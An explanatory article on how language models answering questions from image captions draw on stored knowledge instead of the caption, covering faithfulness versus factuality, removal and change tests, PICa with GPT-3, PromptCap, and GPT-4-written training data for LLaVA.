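# Answering from outside knowledge instead of the supplied description: faithfulness failures in language models

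## Stated, inferred and guessed answers to questions about a description

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Many such models take in only text, but they can still answer questions about a photograph if given a short description of it, a *caption*, in place of the picture. Researchers use this arrangement to measure how much a caption conveys and to write training material for other models. Its characteristic fault is that the text-only model, or *reader*, sometimes answers with facts that the caption does not contain. Those facts come from *stored knowledge*, which is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Papers mostly call this parametric knowledge. The *supplied context* is the caption, or whatever else the model receives as evidence for its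 answer.

In an invented example, a caption reads, "A woman in a yellow raincoat waits at a bus stop in the rain." A user asks the reader five questions and gets five confident answers.

| Question | Answer | How the answer relates to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the coat? | Yellow | *Stated*: the caption contains it |
| Is the pavement wet? | Yes | *Inferred*: it follows once one adds general knowledge that hardly ever fails |
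| Is she holding an umbrella? | Yes | *Guessed*: general knowledge makes it likely, but the caption leaves it open |
| Which city is this? | London | *Unsupported*: nothing in the caption favours one city over another |
| Is the coat red? | Yes | *Contradicted*: the caption rules it out |

The colour of the coat is in the caption. Readers have to infer that the pavement is wet, using the outside knowledge that rain wets the ground, but few would object to that inference. An umbrella is only a guess, because although people often carry one in the rain, a woman in a raincoat may have left hers at home.

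Human readers also have trouble judging what a description leaves open. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), about 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, "using only the caption and what you know about the world". Other workers then relabelled about 57,000 of the resulting pairs of captions and sentences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.77 for the false sentences, 0.72 for the true ones and 0.60 for those that might be true. In one pair, the caption described a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the sentence described a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three of five people judged that the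 caption left this open, one that the sentence followed from the caption, and one that it contradicted the caption.

### Faithful and factual

An answer is *faithful* if the supplied context supports it. It is *factual* if it is true of the world, which for a question about a photograph means true of the photograph. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies this distinction to machine-written news summaries and uses "factual hallucination" for material that is correct but absent from the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts the distinction, but notes that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing. The word "hallucination" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a false statement or an unsupported one. *FaithEval* (Ming,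 Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "factual hallucination" for an answer that departs from world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for one that departs from the supplied context.

The raincoat example can show all four combinations of faithful and factual. Suppose the woman in the photograph is holding an umbrella that the caption doesn't mention, and is at a tram stop, which the caption's writer mistook for a bus stop. "Her coat is yellow" is then faithful and factual. "She is at a bus stop" is faithful but false, "she is holding an umbrella" is true but unfaithful, and "her coat is red" is neither faithful nor true. The reader sees only the caption and can't discover the tram, so the caption's writer is responsible for that error. The reader alone is responsible for the umbrella answer, and checking it against the photograph would not reveal the fault, because the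 answer is true.

Whether using outside knowledge is a fault depends on the task, and for many questions the user wants it. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may include true information that is missing from the source, though they were willing to accept it themselves. But in the summaries they studied, which covered 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the material that systems had added from outside the article was wrong.

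### Why an answer is always available

Given a question and a description, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and so to every possible answer, written p(answer | question, description). Without the description, the model still assigns probabilities to answers, p(answer | question), and these are far from uniform. Many raincoats in books and on websites are yellow, so a model with no caption will probably put a large share of its probability on "yellow". It will also give some cities a higher probability than others. The model therefore always has candidate answers, even when the description supplies none. *Declining*, that is, replying that the caption does not settle the matter, is also a string of words with a probability, and that probability must be higher than the probability of "London" for declining to be the more likely reply.

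Language models often fail to say "I don't know" when they should. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests this may be partly because a common form of late-stage training rewards correct answers and often treats a proper "I don't know" as a mistake.

The gap between the two distributions measures how much work the description does. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the *persuasion score* of a context as

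Σ p(a | question, context) · log [ p(a | question, context) / p(a | question) ],

where the sum runs over all answers a. The score is zero when the context changes nothing. Some made-up numbers show how it behaves. Let the question alone give yellow 60%, red 25% and green 15%, and let a perfectly faithful reader put 98% on the colour in the caption and split the rest evenly. The yellow caption then scores 0.42 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), while a caption with a green raincoat scores 1.77. A caption that agrees with expectation hardly moves even an ideal reader, and for that reason ordinary scenes are poor places to find out whether a reader uses its evidence.

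Du and colleagues also average this score over many contexts to get the *susceptibility* of a question about a given person or thing. They expected stored knowledge to have more influence when the subject appeared often in the model's training data. For example, a model told that Harry hugged Voldemort may still rate the two as enemies, but it has little besides the context to use when told that Susie hugged Alia. In the one model they examined closely, questions about familiar names did have lower susceptibility. However, the persuasion score measures only how far the answers moved, not in which direction. A reader that was told a raincoat was green and switched its answer from yellow to red would still score well. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, replace the score with a measure of how far the answers move towards a chosen target distribution.

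### Removing the evidence and changing it

Most experiments don't need such fine distinctions and use one or both of two simple tests. The *removal test* takes away the description, or just the relevant fact, and repeats the question. If the answer stays the same, the reader did not need the evidence. A reader's *blind baseline* is its score over many questions with the whole description withheld. The *change test* alters a described fact and checks whether the answer changes to match. For example, if a yellow raincoat is changed to green, the answer should change from "yellow" to "green".

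Zhang and colleagues built a large removal test for text passages, pairing each of about 3,300 questions with a passage that contains the answer and a near-copy in which they had replaced the key fact, deleted it or made it vague. They told 39 models to answer from the passage alone and otherwise to reply "I don't know". For 35 of the models, answering without evidence was clearly a more common error than declining when the evidence was there. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 33% of the time with the fact missing and declined 8% of the time with the fact present. Some of these unsupported answers were wrong. Others were right, and must have come from stored knowledge or luck because the evidence was gone. Zhang and colleagues call this *leakage*. Every model showed some, and in most model families it increased with model size.

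The removal test alone can mislead. A reader that answers "yellow" both with and without the caption may still have read the caption, since it happens to agree with outside knowledge. The change test separates the two sources by making them disagree, as swapped-fact experiments on text passages do on a large scale. However, the altered scene can become so odd that a careful reader might reasonably suspect a misprint.

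Neither test shows whether the description supports the umbrella answer. Changing "in the rain" to "in the sun" will probably stop the reader from saying that the woman has an umbrella, so the answer does depend on the description. It is still unsupported, because the caption never says she has one. The tests catch answers that ignore the description, but someone has to judge what the description supports to catch guesses that it merely prompted.

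### Why outside-knowledge answers undermine faithfulness

The user sees five answers in the same tone, with nothing to show that "yellow" comes from the caption and "London" has no particular source. The user can't check the answers against the photograph, which is why they needed the reader. This is a problem even if most of the guesses turn out to be right, because the user asked about this woman at this stop and the reader has reported what such women are usually like.

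Correct guesses also hide the fault from the people who test models. The clearest evidence comes from *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text, so it bears on captions only by analogy. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models to count the part. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. On an ordinary picture the usual number is also the correct one, so testers cannot tell from a high score whether a model used the picture or outside knowledge. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best score of any model on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, behind two open models.

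Of the wrong answers on altered pictures, 77% gave the usual count. Models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when a part had been removed from the picture, but only 22–36% of the time when parts had been added. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so the figure for removed parts is the most worrying one for a text-only reader. A warning that counts might be unrealistic raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points.

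*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports an even steeper fall. Asked whether a picture showed "an animal with 4 legs", models were right on every original but on only 25.11% of the altered versions, which included a five-legged puma. The fall may partly reflect a bias towards "yes", since that was the right answer for every original and the wrong one for every altered picture. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because of this bias, and their counting result also shows a fall.

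So the errors are concentrated in unusual scenes, where a user most needs the evidence. Anyone can guess the ordinary details, such as a puma having four legs, without it.

How often this matters in practice is less certain. Augenstein's 2025 lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports that outright conflicts between text and stored knowledge are rare in material that real search systems retrieve, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. But it also reports that models rely more on memory for common-sense questions, where conflicts are fewer. Questions about captions are largely common-sense questions, so a model could answer thousands of them correctly from memory before a caption described something unusual, such as a green raincoat.

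### Where inference ends

Logic alone does not settle which inferences from a description are acceptable and which are guesses, so someone has to set a rule. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) sets one in its guidelines for the people who labelled its August 2026 benchmark. The benchmark contains 20,000 answers about images in four languages, including 1,600 that humans wrote with deliberate mistakes. The guidelines count an answer as a hallucination if it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be" given the image. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the image shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background.

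Both sentences draw on outside knowledge, but only the Paris one uses it to interpret something visible. Even that is not a strict deduction, because Las Vegas also has an Eiffel Tower. In the other examples, an annotator marks "teacher" unless, for example, the man is standing in front of a class, and marks "Mexican" if the restaurant has no recognisable food or sign. "He looks sad because he lost his job" passes if the picture shows a termination notice and a box of office belongings. The annotator leaves hedges such as "it looks like" unmarked and judges the claim that follows as if it were unhedged. Under these rules, an annotator would accept the wet pavement but mark the umbrella and London.

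Other rules put the line elsewhere. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, decline to force a choice. They sort sentences in summaries by what the document entails, setting apart knowledge of language from knowledge of the world:

- *explicitly supported*: the document entails the sentence and contains an equivalent of each event, relation or state in it;
- *implicitly supported*: the document entails the sentence without spelling all of it out;
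- *out-dependent*: the document entails it only together with outside knowledge;
- *fabricated*: not even the two together entail it;
- *contradicting*: the document entails its opposite.

Their example of an out-dependent sentence is about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article mentions his green jackets, the summary has him winning the Masters, and only a reader who knows golf can see that these mean the same thing. Paris would also be out-dependent and, strictly, the wet pavement would be too. The umbrella would count as a fabrication, like London, because the scheme doesn't take likelihood into account.

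Of the 2,044 sentences they labelled, about 9% were out-dependent and 12% were fabricated. For OpenAI's GPT-5, 16% of sentences fell into the uncertain classes, mostly as out-dependent, and 6% were unfaithful. Nearly everything added in the 2020 summaries was wrong, so this suggests that newer models' additions are more often true, though the two studies used different documents and categories. The choice between a strict rule and a lenient one therefore matters more, because the two now give different results for a larger share of what models write.

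Researchers who use another model as a grader put such rules in its instructions. In *HumaniBench* (2025), a plausible detail counts as an error if the supplied material lacks it, but the same instructions also accept a claim if it does "at least not conflict with" the source. The umbrella is therefore an error under the first rule but acceptable under the second. The instructions in *Play Favorites* (2025) are looser. They count an answer as unfaithful only if it contradicts the context, or if the task requires grounding in the context and the answer lacks it. Otherwise, the model may use its own knowledge "even if unverifiable", so whether the umbrella is acceptable depends on how the user worded the request.

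People given a written rule still disagree about some answers. Mickus and colleagues had three people label each answer. Their agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for the human-written ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

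## GPT-3 answering questions about photographs from one-line captions (2021)

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took in only text, but its 175 billion weights held a great deal of general knowledge. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, Yang, Gan and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) used that knowledge to answer questions about photographs by giving GPT-3 captions in place of the pictures. Their method, PICa, scored 48.0% on a test of questions that need outside knowledge, compared with 39.4% for the best earlier system trained on that test. Leading models now take images directly, so PICa is mainly of historical interest as a way to answer such questions, but it remains the clearest early case of a model that has to answer whether or not the caption helps.

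### How the method works

A captioning model writes one sentence about the photograph. GPT-3 then receives a prompt that begins with the instruction "Please answer the question according to the above context." Nothing comes before this instruction, but each question after it is preceded by a caption labelled "Context". The prompt continues with up to 16 solved examples, about as many as GPT-3's input could hold, each with a caption, a question and an answer. It ends with the new caption and question, followed by "A:", and GPT-3 continues the text. In one case, the caption described people with umbrellas in a parking lot as it snowed, and the question was about the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen. GPT-3 answered "32 degrees".

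The prompt gives GPT-3 no option to decline, though later tests include one. Every solved example ends in an answer. The scoring compares GPT-3's answer with those of several human annotators, so "I don't know" would almost always score zero, while a guess might match.

Yang and colleagues tested a basic version, which picks its solved examples at random, and a full version. The full version picks examples whose questions and pictures resemble the new question and picture, runs GPT-3 five times with different sets of examples, and keeps the answer GPT-3 gave the highest probability. However, GPT-3 can give a guess about an ordinary scene as high a probability as an answer taken from the caption.

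### The score without a caption

The main test was OK-VQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about everyday photographs. Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019), in *OK-VQA*, asked crowd workers for questions that require outside knowledge, and then filtered out by hand those that did not. Yang and colleagues varied what GPT-3 received about each picture and always supplied 16 solved examples:

| Description of the photograph | Basic version (%) | Full version (%) |
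|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 30.1 |
| One caption from the captioning model | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| One human caption | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| Five human captions | 48.0 | 53.3 |

In the basic version, replacing the machine's caption with a human one made almost no difference, but using five human captions raised the score by about six points. Errors in the machine's captions therefore probably mattered less than how little of a photograph one sentence can describe.

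The first row is the blind baseline, in which the model had no information about the photograph. The full version still reached almost two thirds of its score with a caption. Some questions can be answered with little help from the picture, such as "Why are they carving pumpkins?" or a question about who is famous for doing "this" in a lightning storm (Benjamin Franklin, with his kite).

If the scores are treated as simple percentages of questions, GPT-3 answered 30.1% correctly without a caption and 46.9% with one. These totals do not show how many questions it got right both times, so they cannot establish that it ignored the caption in two thirds of its correct answers. All the questions it got right without a caption could be among those it got right with one. In principle the two groups could also be entirely separate, because together they make up less than 100%. The questions that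 GPT-3 answered correctly only with the caption's help therefore make up between 16.8% and 46.9% of the test. The low end is more plausible, since a caption should seldom spoil an answer that GPT-3 could give without it, but only question-by-question results could give the exact share.

The blind score also doesn't measure stored knowledge alone, because the solved examples show what sort of answer the annotators gave and how they worded it, which matters when the scoring compares words. With a caption but no solved examples, the basic version scored 17.5%, less than it scored with examples and no caption. The content of the examples matters too. In a version that also used image tags (single words from a tagging service), random examples gave 43.3%, examples with dissimilar questions gave 40.1%, and examples chosen for their similarity to both the test question and its correct answer gave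 49.1%. That last figure is a ceiling, because choosing examples that way requires knowing the answer. Solved examples also help newer models. In *Vision-Language-Vision Auto-Encoder* (2025), they added about 15 points on OK-VQA when DeepSeek-V3 answered from that paper's own captions.

Still, hints from 16 examples are unlikely to account for the whole 24.2%. Marino and colleagues had removed questions until no answer was the most common response to more than five of them, so that a system could gain little by learning which answers were frequent. A small network that they trained on the questions without the pictures scored 14.9%. GPT-3 did better with 16 examples than this network did with thousands, most likely because of what it had already learned.

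### PICa beside human guessers

Yang and colleagues also tested PICa on VQAv2, a much larger set of questions, mostly about visible details such as colours and counts. It scored 56.1% with a machine-generated caption and 59.7% with five human captions. They quote human scores of 40.8% from the question alone, 57.5% from the question and a human caption, and 83.3% with the image. On these figures, GPT-3 did about as well with a machine-generated caption as people did with a human one.

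The human figures come from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which used the original version of the test and measured the caption score on a subset of 3,000 questions about 1,000 images. Its question writers were told to stump a "smart robot" that could already name every object in a scene, which steered them towards details that captions leave out. A caption closed only about two fifths of the gap between people's scores when guessing and when seeing the picture.

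*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) then rebuilt the dataset because systems could score well on it without using the images. In the original, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. For the new version, VQAv2, workers found a similar photograph with a different answer for each question. A network given only the questions scored 48.2% when trained and tested on the old set and 43.0% on the new one. People who guess without the picture would presumably lose points as well, so the human scores of 40.8% and 57.5% are probably too high for VQAv2. GPT-3 also had solved examples to learn from. Its near-tie with people is therefore rough, but these differences can't explain the large gap below the score with the image.

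For 22% of the questions, the workers could not find a suitable second photograph, partly because some answers hardly vary. It is difficult, for example, to find a picture of a banana that isn't yellow. Knowing what things usually look like therefore still helps a reader score well on the rebalanced test.

### White walls and a black jacket

Yang and colleagues print several VQAv2 answers in full, and four of them show how the scoring treats guesses.

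| Caption | Question | GPT-3's answer | Result | Basis in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A silver refrigerator freezer sitting inside of a kitchen" | Colour of the fridge | Silver | Correct | Stated |
| "A bedroom with a desk, chair, computer and pictures on the wall" | Colour of the walls | White | Correct | None |
| "A computer monitor sitting on top of a desk" | Kind of sign above the doorway | Exit | Correct | None |
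| "A man flying through the air while riding a snowboard" | Colour of the man's jacket | Black | Wrong (red) | None |

The bedroom caption mentions the wall but not its colour, and the snowboarding caption doesn't mention a jacket at all. In both cases GPT-3 supplied a common colour for that kind of thing. Yang and colleagues describe the wall answer as a guess that bedroom walls are usually white. The full version could also use image tags, which the paper does not print for these examples. Only the jacket answer lost marks, because the wall was white but the jacket wasn't black.

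In the terms of the previous section, "silver" is faithful and factual, "white" is factual but unfaithful, and "black" is neither. A measure of how well GPT-3 reads captions should count the wall and jacket questions together, because the correct reply to both was that the caption doesn't give the answer.

Colour questions make up about 9% of the original VQA dataset. In Agrawal and colleagues' data, people scored 28.7% on "what color" questions without the picture and 86.1% with it. A model that guesses colours will therefore often be wrong, but it will be right often enough to raise its overall score.

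### When the question asks for outside knowledge

Using outside knowledge is arguably not a fault here, because OK-VQA is designed to test it. A model that used only the caption would fail. One question asks which American president is associated with the teddy bear in a photograph, and a caption would not normally mention Theodore Roosevelt. For another photograph, PICa received the caption "A blue and yellow train traveling down train tracks" and the question of when this type of transportation was invented. GPT-3 answered "1804", as did four of the five annotators. This was what the user wanted, and PICa's advantage over earlier systems came largely from answers of this kind.

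Using knowledge about something the caption describes differs from inventing a detail the caption leaves out. One way to tell them apart is to imagine every photograph that would fit the caption. The date of the first train is the same whichever train is pictured, so the caption and general knowledge together settle the answer. The snowboarder's jacket, however, is red in some of those photographs and black in others, and its color can't be worked out from knowledge about snowboarding. Ding and colleagues make much the same distinction between "out-dependent" and "fabricated" sentences, as described in the previous section.

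Other examples that Yang and colleagues print are harder to classify with this distinction. For a man riding a snowboard down a slope, the question was who invented the equipment, and GPT-3 answered "tom sim". The inventor does not vary from one photograph to another, so this is knowledge about a described thing. But the answer is disputed. Tom Sims was a pioneer of the sport, and many people credit Sherman Poppen, who made a forerunner of the snowboard in 1965. The test shows that the caption gave enough information to identify the equipment, but not whether the fact GPT-3 recalled is true. Three annotators' answers also leave the "s" off "Sims", so GPT-3 may have copied the name from a solved example.

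Another question, about a train in a lush green forest, was "Is this the amazon or sahara?" The caption fits forests on several continents, and without the question, "Amazon" would be as unsupported as "London" was for the woman at the bus stop. But the question gives only two options, and general knowledge rules out the desert. The answer is supported if one accepts the questioner's assumption that it must be one of the two, which a careful reader might point out.

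In a third case, the caption gave GPT-3 no basis for its answer. The question was what type of glass the cups were made of, but the caption described a table with a vase of flowers and didn't mention cups, which could be any sort of glass. GPT-3 answered "crystal" and received full marks because two of the five annotators had written the same. The others wrote "plexi", "bordeaux" and "vase", so even people who could see the photograph disagreed. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-3 complete the phrase "This is because" after each answer, and here it wrote that crystal glass is transparent and clear. That is true but gives no reason to think that these cups were crystal. The explanation is also weak evidence of how the answer arose, because GPT-3 wrote it after the answer.

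Some questions require both outside knowledge and a visual detail that the caption omits. *GeReA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a caption about an airplane parked in a jungle and a question about the type of trees. Identifying the trees takes botanical knowledge and a view of their leaves. With only the caption, according to the paper, GPT-3 can make only a "biased and aimless surmise".

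The distinction therefore works reasonably well for single answers but not for whole datasets, since OK-VQA includes the train, cup and tree examples and its total score combines them.

An experiment with PromptCap, a later captioning system, suggests that the reader's knowledge and the caption's detail also have separate effects in practice. Hu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTCAP*, changed the reader and the captions separately. With the same captions, replacing Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter reader, with GPT-3 raised the OK-VQA score from 42.0% to 60.4%, but the VQAv2 score only from 70.9% to 74.1%. With GPT-3 as the reader, replacing generic captions with PromptCap's raised OK-VQA from 56.6% to 60.4% and VQAv2 from 64.9% to 74.1%. The more knowledgeable reader therefore helped more on OK-VQA, which tests outside knowledge, while better captions helped more on VQAv2, which mostly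 tests visible detail. The comparison of readers is slightly unfair to Flan-T5, which had room for only 16 solved examples, while GPT-3 had 32.

### Captions written with the question in view

PromptCap addresses missing details by showing the captioning model the question. If a user asks what kind of food the restaurant on a sign serves, a generic caption may mention only a traffic light on a city street. PromptCap's caption includes the word "McDonald's", so the language model no longer has to guess what the sign says, though it still relies on its own knowledge of what the restaurant serves.

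No collection of such captions existed, so Hu and colleagues made one with GPT-3. For each training question from VQAv2, they gave GPT-3 five human captions of the photograph, the question and the correct answer, and asked it to write a caption that would help someone answer. They also gave it 20 examples written by people. GPT-3 wrote five candidates per question. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3 answer the question from each candidate and kept the one that produced the closest answer to the correct one, breaking ties by choosing the caption most like the human ones. They then trained a captioning model to produce these captions from the photograph and the question.

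GPT-3 never saw the pictures when it wrote these training captions, and it took the missing details from the recorded answers. One of the 20 examples turns five captions about pancakes with bananas into a caption that says the pancakes were "cooked at ihop", an American restaurant chain, because that was the recorded answer. None of the five captions mentions a restaurant, and the photograph may not show one either. A captioning model trained on such examples learns to put an answer in its caption whether or not the photograph shows it. The filter doesn't catch this, because it checks whether the caption leads to the expected answer, not whether it fits the photograph. It could also pass a caption that lacks the detail, if GPT-3 can guess the answer anyway.

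The remedy can therefore move the guess from the reader to the captioning model. If a caption wrongly says that the jacket is black, the answer "black" is faithful but false, like the bus stop in the previous section. Hu and colleagues report that most of the failures on OK-VQA came from captions that were unhelpful or untrue. Accuracy alone can't show whether the method reduces guessing or relocates it, because that depends a good deal on how often the captions were untrue.

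Question-aware captions do not always raise the score. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) tested 18 models on entrance exams for two Brazilian universities, using captions that GPT-4o wrote either from the image alone or with the exam question in view. On the 610 questions with images, each model's scores with the two kinds of caption were within about three points of each other, and neither kind was consistently better. GPT-4o scored 72.9% with the generic captions, 71.8% with the question-aware ones and 68.3% with no caption. The generic captions were about twice as long as the question-aware ones, which probably explains the difference from PromptCap, where the generic caption was a single sentence. A long description can include the needed detail even if its writer hasn't seen the question. Scores without captions were already high, which left little room for either kind to help, although most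 models gained at least 10 points on questions whose answer options were images.

Longer captions don't solve the problem in general. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 images that each contained enough information to answer a question and replaced them with captions from two models. Only 60.8% of one model's captions and 67.3% of the other's still contained enough to answer the question. The captions left out details such as a small loading spinner on a screen and the fact that dates on a whiteboard were crossed out.

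Researchers continue to use question-aware captions, partly because they allow text-only models to be tested on the same questions as models that accept images. In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used them to test 21 models on written-answer questions from the same universities' exams. A Gemini model from Google wrote each caption with access to the question, and every model received the caption in place of the image, including models that accept images. The models averaged 7.69 out of 10 on questions with images and 8.23 on those without. Santos and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of combining text with images, but none of the 21 models received an image during the test. The captions may have lost information, as they acknowledge, or the questions with images may be harder. A run without captions would show how much of the 7.69 the models could reach from the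 question and their own knowledge.

### Adding knowledge that a model has written

*Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (Saha, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) reverses PICa's arrangement. A small model answers from the photograph and from notes by Llama 3.3, a large text-only model given only the question and a one-sentence caption. The notes list what to look for, what to ignore and what outside knowledge the question needs. For a photograph of adults drinking wine and the question of how old one must be to do this in Canada, the notes mention the man, the woman and the wine. They correctly identify "legal drinking age in Canada" as the knowledge needed, but don't give the age.

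Saha and colleagues fed the notes to the small model in two ways. Combining them with a summary of the image just before the answer raised exact matches from 29.4% to 39.4%. Using them to change how the model processed the image at several deeper stages gave only 31.8%. With the deeper method, accuracy fell from 25.4% to 10.0% on "who" questions and from 65.2% to 45.6% on yes/no questions. Accuracy on counting questions stayed at about 6% with either method. These scores aren't directly comparable with PICa's because the test used a small part of OK-VQA, limited to questions with one of the 500 most common answers, with paraphrases added.

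The gain on that subset is real, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from outside knowledge of the kind in the 1804 train example. Colour questions were among those that improved most, and answering them usually requires looking at the photograph, which Llama had no access to. Unless the captions named the colours, its notes could help only by directing the small model to the right object or by suggesting what colour such things usually are. Saha and colleagues did not test notes written from the question alone, which would have helped to separate these two effects.

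## Training conversations that GPT-4 wrote from captions it could not check (2023–2024)

PromptCap's training captions were an early case of a text-only model writing what a second model would learn to say about photographs. The practice soon grew much larger. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a vision-language model that learned to converse about images from 158,000 examples written by GPT-4, which saw none of the images. When GPT-4 filled a gap in a caption with a guess, LLaVA's training treated the guess as a correct answer, so LLaVA could also learn to answer from outside knowledge.

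Liu and colleagues had few alternatives to GPT-4 for writing the conversations because, according to the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), no strong model that accepted images was publicly available to act as a teacher.

### How GPT-4 wrote the examples

The photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with human captions and labels. GPT-4 received the captions and the coordinates of boxes around the labelled objects. It used these to write 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions, such as what challenges the people in a picture face. Liu and colleagues wrote a few examples by hand for GPT-4 to imitate.

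In their prompt for the conversations, they told GPT-4 that it was "seeing a single image" and should answer accordingly. It was to ask only about things that one could see in the image and answer confidently about, or could confidently tell were absent. They added, "Do not ask any question that cannot be answered confidently", and later warned again against asking about uncertain details.

Liu and colleagues had therefore foreseen the problem, but their rule depends on whether a person could answer the question from the photograph, which GPT-4 couldn't see. Anyone who sees a snowboarder can name the colour of his jacket, so the rule as worded allows that question even if no caption gives the colour. A rule allowing only questions that the captions answer would have excluded it.

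One of the hand-written examples has a more careful answer. Its captions describe a skier in the foothills near a trail sign, and the question is whether this is cross-country or downhill skiing. The sample answer is that the photo doesn't settle it, followed by reasons for thinking cross-country more likely. But the prompt steered GPT-4 away from writing questions of this kind, so it had fewer chances to decline to answer.

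### From caption to training target

Liu and colleagues print one example in full. The captions describe people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. The boxes locate three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, one of which is the SUV. GPT-4's detailed description mixes several kinds of statement:

| GPT-4's description | Captions and boxes | Relation |
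|---|---|---|
| The SUV is black | One caption mentions a black vehicle, another an SUV | Stated |
| A backpack is "near the left rear wheel" | The backpack is left of centre and lower than the SUV; nothing shows which end of the SUV faces the camera | Unsupported |
| A suitcase is "near the center of the parking area" | Its box is at the far left of the picture | Unsupported |
| One of the other cars is behind the SUV and "slightly to the left" | All three are at the SUV's right edge or beyond it | Contradicted |
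| There are two backpacks and two suitcases | There are four labels, but one backpack and one suitcase have almost identical boxes | Stated, but perhaps false |

The last row is probably a labelling error that counts one bag as two, and GPT-4 repeated it faithfully. GPT-4 added the wheel. That detail may well be true, since people usually load an SUV from the back.

GPT-4's wording doesn't distinguish evidence from guesses either. In the conversation it wrote for the same photograph, the SUV is "likely in a public garage" and the people are "likely preparing for a trip", although one caption states both facts outright. The description, by contrast, mentions the rear wheel without hedging.

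For training, Liu and colleagues set the captions and boxes aside. LLaVA receives the photograph and an instruction such as "Describe the following image in detail", and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of GPT-4's answer:

p(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive words, or pieces of words, in the answer. The formula treats "left rear wheel" exactly as it treats "black".

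### Why the trained model asserts what it cannot see

In LLaVA, an image encoder turns the photograph into numbers, and a small connecting layer passes them to a language model called Vicuna. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder fixed throughout, so training could not recover a detail that the encoder had missed. If GPT-4's answer includes such a detail, LLaVA can only learn to predict it from the rest of the scene and the preceding words.

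Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 mentions traffic lights in 30% of its descriptions of busy streets, and the encoder's output doesn't show which streets have them. LLaVA then predicts GPT-4's text best by giving traffic lights a 30% probability for every busy street. If it writes according to these probabilities, it will mention traffic lights in about 30% of its descriptions of busy streets, whether or not there are any.

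LLaVA learns to name an object it has no visual evidence for, whether GPT-4 invented the traffic lights or they were in the image but too small for the encoder to register. Researchers disagree about which case is more common.

### What researchers measured and what they conjectured

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence, in *HalluciDoctor*, that errors in the text cause errors in the model. They estimated that 28.1% of the sentences in LLaVA's training data mentioned an absent object, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects and 33.7% gave a wrong attribute, such as a colour. In one example, GPT-4 added "a few traffic lights" and described people as flying kites when they were sitting and watching. The percentages are rough because Yu and colleagues supplemented COCO's incomplete labels with the output of other programs, and a real object missing from both would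 count as an invention.

Yu and colleagues then cleaned the data. ChatGPT wrote a question about each object, attribute and relation in a description, and three vision-language models answered it from the photograph. If their answers agreed too little with GPT-4's text, ChatGPT removed that part of the description. The share of sentences mentioning an object absent from the photograph fell to 8.3%. They also trained MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on the original and the cleaned data and had them describe 500 new photographs. With the cleaned data, the share of such sentences fell from 35.0% to 19.6% for MiniGPT-4 and from 32.6% to 22.2% for mPLUG-Owl.

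Because only the text had changed, the result is good evidence that the training text affects the model's errors. It is weaker evidence that *false* text does, since the cleaning also removed true details that the three checking models could not detect. The errors that remained after cleaning must have other causes or come from mistakes in the text that the cleaning missed.

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) inspected training data of this kind and concluded that GPT-4 had added no absent objects "at all". They attributed the problem to COCO's labels, which include objects so small or hidden that even people struggle to find them. The traffic lights in Yu and colleagues' example suggest that "at all" is too strong, but the claim fits the SUV description fairly well, because GPT-4 mostly invented positions there rather than objects.

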